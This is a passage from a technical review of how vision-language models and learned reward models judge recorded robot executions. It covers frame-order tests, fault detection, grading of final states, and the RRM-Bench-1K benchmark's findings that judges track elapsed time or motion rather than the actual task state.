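VOC can also help detect failures, since a robot that repeats itself or gets stuck produces frames that are hard to put in order. Ma and colleagues counted an episode as a success if its VOC was above 0.5. On six simulated tasks with two robot arms, this method was right 71% of the time, compared with 62% when they showed the model the full video and asked whether the robot had succeeded. When the frames weren't shuffled, successful and failed episodes had nearly the same VOC scores.

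In GVL, the model can't use neighbouring frames to tell whether a half-open drawer is opening or closing, so some of the information that video was supposed to add is lost. VOC depends only on ranks, so a gentle push and a hard shove can both score 1. Ma and colleagues note that VOC is unsuitable for repetitive tasks such as wiping and stirring, which have no single correct order of frames.

Parac and Ardon tested GVL's lack of memory with a simple grid-world task, "reach a triangle, then reach a circle". Because the objects don't change when the agent visits them, an image of it between the two shapes doesn't show whether the agent has already been to the triangle. They measured GVL's VOC on 200 episodes in which the agent took the best route.

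| Method | VOC |
|---|---|
| GVL with the original images | 0.54 |
| GVL with visited objects marked in yellow | 0.88 |
| GVL applied separately before and after reaching the triangle | 0.99 |

The yellow marks put the agent's history into each image. Splitting the episode at the triangle works even better and doesn't require changing the environment, but it does require keeping track of whether the agent has reached the triangle. In RM-VLM, a reward machine does this.

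All 200 episodes were correct, so this test doesn't show what GVL would do if the agent visited the circle first. The marks would show this mistake only in the middle of the episode, when the circle is yellow and the triangle isn't. By the end, both are yellow whichever the agent visited first.

Parac and Ardon also trained agents from fixed sets of recordings, which connects these measurements to what agents learn. The table gives success rates on two tasks where order matters and two where it doesn't. "Success judgment" is a reward for episodes that the vision-language model judges complete.

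| Task | GVL | Success judgment | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit red, green and blue triangles in order (grid world) | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Pick up red, green and blue boxes in order (3D environment) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Open a drawer and a window (robot arm) | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Put a cube in a drawer (robot arm) | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.87 |

In the first two tasks, the agents trained with GVL and success judgments had policies with memory, so their failures are more likely due to the rewards than to an inability to remember earlier steps. But RM-VLM also had a large advantage on the cube task, which doesn't specify an order, so part of its benefit must come from asking the model simple questions about individual images instead of having it judge a whole task. Experts wrote the reward machines that RM-VLM used in these experiments, although a language model produced equivalent ones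 in 114 of 120 attempts.

### What is known about S3D and MineCLIP

A search found no published antonym, reversal or shuffling test of the scores that S3D and MineCLIP provide as rewards. ViSTa includes 53 Minecraft videos, but Wybitul and colleagues didn't test MineCLIP on them. *Synopses of Movie Narratives* (2022) trained a separate model to put movie segments in order using features from the S3D network trained on HowTo100M, so the result is weak evidence about S3D's own score.

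The designs of the two models determine some of the test results in advance. S3D would fail any test that only reorders the words of a caption, because its text network ignores word order. It could still pass an antonym test, because "open" and "close" are different words, or a reversal test, because its video network is sensitive to frame order. The averaging version of MineCLIP would fail any test that only rearranges the 16 frames it receives, but the attention version might pass.

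These tests would take little compute, since scoring a few thousand clips doesn't require training an agent. For RoboCLIP, one could score the twirling demonstration against itself, its reversal and a shuffled copy. If the three scores were nearly equal, matching unusual wrist positions would explain the twirl that the robot learned better than matching the movement would.

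## Judging recorded robot executions

Researchers collect recordings of robots attempting tasks, have people judge them, and compare those judgments with the models'. This shows how models rate the mistakes that robots actually make, such as squeezing a slice of bread or hitting a bowl on the way to a plate. Controlled tests, in which researchers edit a clip or a caption and check whether the score changes, don't show this.

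### Faults in successful attempts

*Task Success is not Enough* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether general-purpose models notice bad behavior when the robot reaches its goal. The researchers collected 175 videos of 51 household tasks and built 114 test cases from them. Each case includes faulty videos, a good video of the same task and a list of the faults people saw. In one case, the robot hands a person a pair of scissors point first. For safety, the researchers made most of the recordings with a hand-held grabber that resembles a robot's gripper.

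GPT-4V, OpenAI's image model at the time, received up to 30 frames of a video and listed anything undesirable. It caught 69% of the known faults, and 62% of its criticisms were valid. Many of the invalid ones described events that never happened.

The 69% overstates how well GPT-4V judged the videos. GPT-4V reported faults in 106 of the 114 faulty videos, but also in 107 of the 114 good ones (author's conversion from percentages). A reward that subtracted a point whenever it reported a fault would have been nearly constant, so an agent could have learned very little from it. By contrast, Gemini 1.0 Pro, which could take only 16 frames, accepted 72% of the good videos but caught only 18% of the faults.

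GPT-4V mostly had trouble seeing what happened in the videos. When people wrote descriptions of each step of the faulty videos, GPT-4 identified the bad step in 110 of 114 cases, although a written description already picks out the details that matter. In another test, people checked the events that GPT-4V had mentioned and told it which ones hadn't occurred. The share of valid criticisms rose to 98%, and false alarms fell to 2 of the 114 good videos, but GPT-4V caught slightly fewer faults (63%) because it tended to delete a criticism instead of correcting it. These results show what the model could do with a perfect checker, but the people who did the checking could have judged the videos themselves.

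GPT-4V did much better when it compared two videos. Given a good and a faulty video of the same task, it picked the good one 96% of the time. However, only 61% of the criticisms it gave to explain its choices were valid. When the two videos were equally good because one was a mirror image of the other, it nearly always reported a flaw in one of them. Comparisons like these could train a reward model, as in RL-VLM-F, but the false differences between equally good videos would add noise.

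Only some of the faults are strictly about manner, meaning that they leave no trace in the last frame. In one video, the robot drops a ceramic bowl into a box, where it lands on its side, bounces and comes to rest upright, so the last frame looks the same as after a careful placement. In other videos, the robot spills juice on the table or pushes a pot towards the edge, and the last frame can show the fault. Guan and colleagues don't report separate results for faults that leave no trace, and GPT-4V may have caught fewer of those.

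The researchers also passed GPT-4V's criticisms to a language model that was programming a robot arm. After about five rounds, the arm gripped a piece of bread with minimal force. Squeezing too hard deforms the bread, which is visible on video. On another task, GPT-4V's criticism was that sauce dripped from a spoon on its way from a jar to a bowl. The language model changed the spoon's path, but the robot still didn't wait for the sauce to drip back into the jar, because the criticism didn't include the cause. A numerical reward gives even less information about causes, though an agent trained on one might learn to wait by trial and error.

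### Newer judges and human preferences

GPT-4V is long out of date. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three more recent reward models: GVL, which scores shuffled frames, with GPT-5 as its vision-language model; ReWiND, which they trained on Open X-Embodiment; and Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model fine-tuned to estimate progress.

The recordings came from RoboArena, a project in which people test several robot policies on the same task, without knowing which is which, and score each attempt from 0 to 100. For every two attempts with different human scores, Tian and colleagues checked whether each model's total rewards put them in the same order. Guessing would match the human order half the time. The three models matched it 72% to 77% of the time on picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% on tasks involving tools.

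Two recordings show what the models miss. In one, the instruction is to lift a lid with both hands and put it down carefully without hitting a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three models still give high rewards. In the other, a robot pours nuts onto a plate and some land beside it, but the rewards from GVL and ReWiND keep rising. The lid case is more worrying because the instruction explicitly ruled out the collision.

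The accuracy figures are weaker evidence about manner than these two recordings. The human scores also reflect how much of the task the robot completed, so a model could disagree with them because it misjudged the result. Adding up the rewards from every step could also explain some of the disagreements, if the attempts differed in length. Suppose one attempt succeeds in 10 steps, with rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, for a total of 5.5. Another gets stuck halfway and earns 0.5 at each of 20 steps, for a total of 10. The failed attempt would rank higher even though the model scored every step correctly.

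Tian and colleagues blame a lack of recorded failures in the training data. To test this, they put examples of failures in GVL's prompt. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. On pouring and tool use, accuracy improved by about 10%, but only when the examples also included a reward for every step of the failed attempt. With such an example, GVL's reward dropped sharply when a robot let go of a wiper. The examples came from the same tasks that GVL then judged, so we don't know whether examples of careless pouring would help it recognise careless wiping.

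Another possible explanation is that video leaves out force, touch and sound. Tian and colleagues reply that people judge these attempts well without sensor readings. That argument is convincing when the fault is visible, such as a collision or a spill, but less so when it is how hard a gripper squeezes. The people who ran the trials may also have seen and heard more than the cameras recorded.

### Judges that grade the final state

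Some judges are designed to ignore how the robot performs a task. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two vision-language models to grade whole episodes from 1 to 5. Their rubric describes only the final state, with 1 for no relevant change and 5 for meeting every requirement. If the instruction is "close the drawer", a gentle push and a slam should both get a 5.

Most of the training videos show successes, so Lee and colleagues made failures from them by either replacing the instruction with one that the video doesn't fulfil or keeping the instruction and cutting the video short. Shortened clips, such as one that stops while the hand is still approaching a drawer, train the model not to give credit for a result that is expected but not shown. Without the shortened clips, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.08 grades, and without either kind of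 failure it rose to 1.45.

The test set contains failures made in the same two ways, so some of this benefit may come from familiarity with such failures. On RoboArena's natural attempts, the error was about 0.8 for all three versions.

The larger model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest error of the 22 models tested, at 0.67 grades. GPT-5 mini came next with 0.69, and GPT-5 had 0.81. Lee and colleagues then used the grades as the only reward for training a real robot arm. The table gives the arm's success rates over 20 trials.

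| Reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

So a grade for the final state can be enough to teach a robot to open a drawer. None of these rewards encouraged the robot to open it gently, since the person also rewarded only success.

Chen (2026) presents RoboJev, a judge of success that estimates the probability that the robot has completed the instruction by the end of the attempt. It takes ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera, plus the last frame from any other cameras. On 268 recordings of one type of robot arm, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 95.2%. GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% with four frames. Chen warns that widely spaced frames can miss a spill or a brief contact. A judge that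 is very reliable about success can therefore still miss the events that distinguish a careful attempt from a careless one.

### Ending, time and motion

A score that rises during a successful recording could depend on the end segment, elapsed time or visible motion. A judge relies on the end segment if the last frames largely determine its score, whatever came before. It relies on elapsed time if the score rises just because the recording has gone on longer, and on visible motion if the score rises because the robot moves as it would in a successful attempt, even when the movement has no effect.

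These faults are easy to confuse because successful recordings usually contain all three cues: the robot moves, time passes, and the result appears at the end. The table shows how the cues can occur separately in four imagined recordings for the instruction "close the drawer". Each column gives the final score from a judge that uses only one cue.

| Recording | End segment | Elapsed time | Visible motion |
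|---|---|---|---|
| The arm rests for 10 seconds beside an open drawer | low | high | low |
| The arm makes a pushing movement for 10 seconds but misses the drawer | low | high | high |
| The arm rests for 10 seconds beside a drawer that was already shut | high | high | low |
| The arm shuts the drawer in 2 seconds and the recording stops | high | low | high |

Judging an execution by its end segment is reasonable if the instruction only asks for the drawer to be shut, but not if it also says how to shut it. Relying on time or motion can give the wrong answer even about whether the task succeeded.

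### A benchmark of natural failures

In November 2026, Liang and colleagues released RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark for distinguishing a task's actual state from the cues that usually accompany it. It contains 1,117 videos of five types of robot performing 52 tasks, filmed by up to three cameras. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures are real, not edited successes.

Annotators marked when the robot met each of a task's conditions and when it undid one. A program turned these marks into a task-state score for every moment. In one recording, a robot is putting books on a shelf when it knocks the shelf over, and the score falls to zero. Liang and colleagues collected the most informative recordings in four contrast suites:

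- **Motion without effect:** the robot makes the right movement but nothing comes of it, as when it wipes with an empty gripper or presses a switch that doesn't flip.
- **Broken constraint:** the robot handles an object successfully but picks the wrong object or destination, forgets an item or skips a required earlier step.
- **Result later lost:** the robot achieves something and then undoes it.
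- **Decisive view missing:** the camera doesn't show what the judge needs to see, though in most cases another camera does.

The 27 evaluators tested were 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose vision-language models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and one model that gives probabilities for fixed answers.

The task-state score doesn't measure manner. A book the robot slides gently onto the shelf counts the same as one it shoves in. RRM-Bench-1K therefore tests whether judges rely on time or motion, and a judge could get a perfect score without detecting rough handling.

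### Good final scores, poor moment-by-moment scores

The best evaluators were good at ranking whole attempts by their final scores. In the 28 tasks where some attempts were more complete than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice.

Moment-by-moment scores were much less reliable. Liang and colleagues checked whether each evaluator's score rose and fell with the task state from second to second. The table shows both kinds of result for six evaluators. "Complete in top tenth" is the share of fully completed attempts among the 10% with the highest final scores. "False credit" is the share of 34 failed attempts from the first two suites that scored at least as high as a typical completed attempt at the same task.

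| Evaluator | Complete in top tenth | False credit | Falls detected | Predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87% | 6% | 24.4% | 73.6% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 90% | 3% | 47.2% | 17.2% |
| Robometer | 100% | 9% | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| RoboReward 4B | 93% | – | 4.4% | 20.9% |
| VLAC-Cut | – | 50% | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| VLAC-8B | 40% | 72% | 28.5% | 12.0% |
| Random choice | 47% | – | – | 9.8% |

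RoboReward was among the best at picking out completed attempts but missed nearly all the falls, partly because its five-grade scale is too coarse to register most changes within a second. Among the specialised models that used a single camera, VLAC-Cut had the best balance of recall and precision on falls, but it scored half of the failed attempts as highly as a completed one.

Accuracy alone would hide these problems. Only 9.8% of the changes in task state were falls, so an evaluator that always answered "rising" would be right about 90% of the time. When Liang and colleagues gave rises and falls equal weight, always answering "rising" still beat half of the specialised single-camera models.

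The results also depend on how the model is shown the video. For the results in the table, GPT-6.1 Sol saw the whole video at one frame per second. When it compared two neighbouring frames instead, it detected more of the falls (35.5%), but only 32.6% of the falls it predicted were real. Comparing two frames may make a local change easier to notice, while seeing the whole video may help the model recognise when that change is unimportant.

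Liang and colleagues conclude that how reliable a judge must be depends on its use. A judge that selects good recordings for training only has to rank whole attempts, but one that gives a reward at every step has to lower it when the robot loses progress. Training on that reward will also push the agent toward behavior that the judge wrongly rewards. They cite an experiment in which training against a fixed learned reward raised both the success rate and the rate of failures with the wrong object.

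### Does elapsed time drive the score?

Liang and colleagues calculated a version of VOC, the correlation with time used to evaluate GVL, on successful videos. They included a control that ignores the video and just reports the time. Its correlation was 1.000, higher than any evaluator's, yet it detected no falls. RoboReward's correlation was also high, at 0.81. A smoothly rising score can be mistaken for understanding, as with a critic trained on a ranking loss that penalises every fall.

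For a harder test, they used 131 attempts in which the task state fell at some point or never reached completion. They compared the evaluator's scores for each attempt with the task state and with elapsed time. In an invented example, the task state goes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0 because the robot loses all its progress at the end, while the evaluator's scores go 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7. The scores have a correlation of 0.98 with time but only 0.31 with the task state.

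For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores correlated more with time than with the task state on most of the 131 attempts. This happened on 75% of attempts for Robometer and about 70% for RoboReward, but 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The median gap between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every evaluator, so the count of 17 overstates how much more closely the scores followed time.

A correlation with time also doesn't prove that a judge measures time. Robots usually move through the stages of a task as time passes, even when they fail, so a judge that responds to those movements would produce a similar curve. Repeating the frames of a pause would help separate the two explanations, because it adds time without adding motion. A few evaluators are meant to track time, such as RynnValue, which predicts how many seconds remain until completion.

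Robometer might rely on time because its training targets for expert videos, like ReWiND's, rise at a constant rate even if the robot pauses. To counter this, *Robometer* follows ReWiND in using rewound clips and setting targets to zero for videos paired with the wrong instruction. All clips also have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality when it compares two attempts.

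These countermeasures seem to have helped with one kind of setback. When a robot lost something it had already achieved, Robometer's score fell 55% of the time, about 40 percentage points more often than it fell overall. A model that only measured elapsed time couldn't do this. But there were just 66 such falls, all from seven attempts, and Robometer's score still rose in 74% of the transitions where the task state fell.

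### Does visible motion drive the score?

In one recording from the first suite, a robot tilts a watering can over a plant but doesn't water it. Six of the nine evaluators that Liang and colleagues plotted, including Claude Opus 5.5, kept or raised their scores after this movement. The movement looked right, which could explain the rise, but so could elapsed time.

A larger comparison makes time a less likely explanation. The benchmark tracks both the task state and an action history, which keeps credit for completed actions even if they had no lasting effect. Liang and colleagues looked at 922 transitions in which the action history advanced but the task state didn't. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 judged pairs of frames one second apart, and reported progress about 10 percentage points more often in these transitions than in those where neither measure advanced. The same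 amount of time passed in both cases, so the difference must come from something in the images.

This doesn't show that the models perceived motion. A tilted can above a plant looks like watering in a single frame, and two still images may suggest that the robot has moved on to the next stage. The models could therefore have erred by relying on familiar poses, and a model that judges single images could make the same mistake.

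Flora-Rewarder and VLAC-Cut showed no such difference, but that doesn't mean they assess effects more accurately. They often reported progress in every condition, including in 52% and 72% of the transitions where the task state fell.

Wrong destinations caused similar errors. In one recording, a robot puts a product in the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5's score rises to full completion. The general-purpose models predicted a fall in progress considerably more often for drops and failed releases than they did overall, but barely more often for wrong placements. A dropped object looks like a setback in any task, but a judge has to check the instruction to see that a neat placement is wrong. Some specialised models did better on wrong placements, but none detected more than half of them.

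As with the lid that hit the bowl, the robot's overall movement matched the task, but the judges gave too little weight to a condition that the movement violated. A word like "gently" sets the same kind of condition, and it may be even harder to check because a gentle touch is often harder to see than a basket.

### When the camera misses the result

Even a good model can misjudge an attempt if the camera doesn't show the result. In one successful attempt, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. Claude Opus 5.5's final score was 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from a camera on the robot's wrist, which faced the front of the drawer. A robot trained on scores from the wrist camera would have received almost no reward for doing the task correctly.

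Liang and colleagues compared 26 evaluators on better and worse views of the same attempts, and 24 did worse at judging rises and falls with the worse view. None of the 27 evaluators could report that the view was insufficient.

A set of 22 videos showed no evidence of the task. Six of the seven general-purpose models labeled 55% to 99% of frame pairs from these videos as progress. The prompt forced a choice between progress and regress, so random guessing would have produced a rate of about half. The higher rates suggest that the models were biased toward rating later frames as better, or that they treated the arm's movement as a sign of progress. When the same models received the whole video and could leave the score unchanged, they labeled at most 7% of the transitions as progress.

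More cameras helped models that had separate inputs for them. SOLE-R1 and all four versions of Robo-Dopamine did better with several views, and a poor main view combined with two others gave them better results than a good view alone. Extra cameras would also help in judging how a task is performed if they showed a contact that the main camera misses.

People sometimes can't judge from the video either. For RoboJev's evaluation, one person labelled 200 recordings from public datasets and couldn't tell in 65 of them whether the robot had succeeded.

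### Isolating the end segment

None of these studies masks the end segment or swaps it between recordings, so they don't directly measure how much a score depends on that segment. RRM-Bench-1K doesn't measure this either, because its failed attempts usually end in a different state from successful ones, and an evaluator could rank the attempts well from the ending alone.

Chen evaluated RoboJev on 459 recordings from laboratories or robots outside its robot training data. With ten frames, RoboJev ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89.0% of the time. This fell to 77.6% with only the final frame from each available camera. Guessing gives 50%, so the final frames alone kept about 70% of the model's advantage over chance (author's calculation).

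The other nine frames clearly helped, but not necessarily by showing how the robot moved. They may have shown which cup was red before the gripper covered it, or whether the drawer was already shut at the start. Chen didn't test the model on everything except the ending. RoboReward's shortened clips do remove the ending, but that also changes the correct grade, because the robot hasn't finished.

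A more direct test could use recordings of two pushes that look alike until the last second, when one closes the drawer and the other stops short. If swapping the last seconds also swapped the scores, the judge would be relying on the ending. A test of manner could add the same last second, showing a closed drawer, to recordings of a gentle push and a slam, with the instruction "gently close the drawer". Equal scores would mean that the difference between the pushes had no effect. In both tests, the scenes would have to match where the recordings join, because a visible jump could itself change the score.
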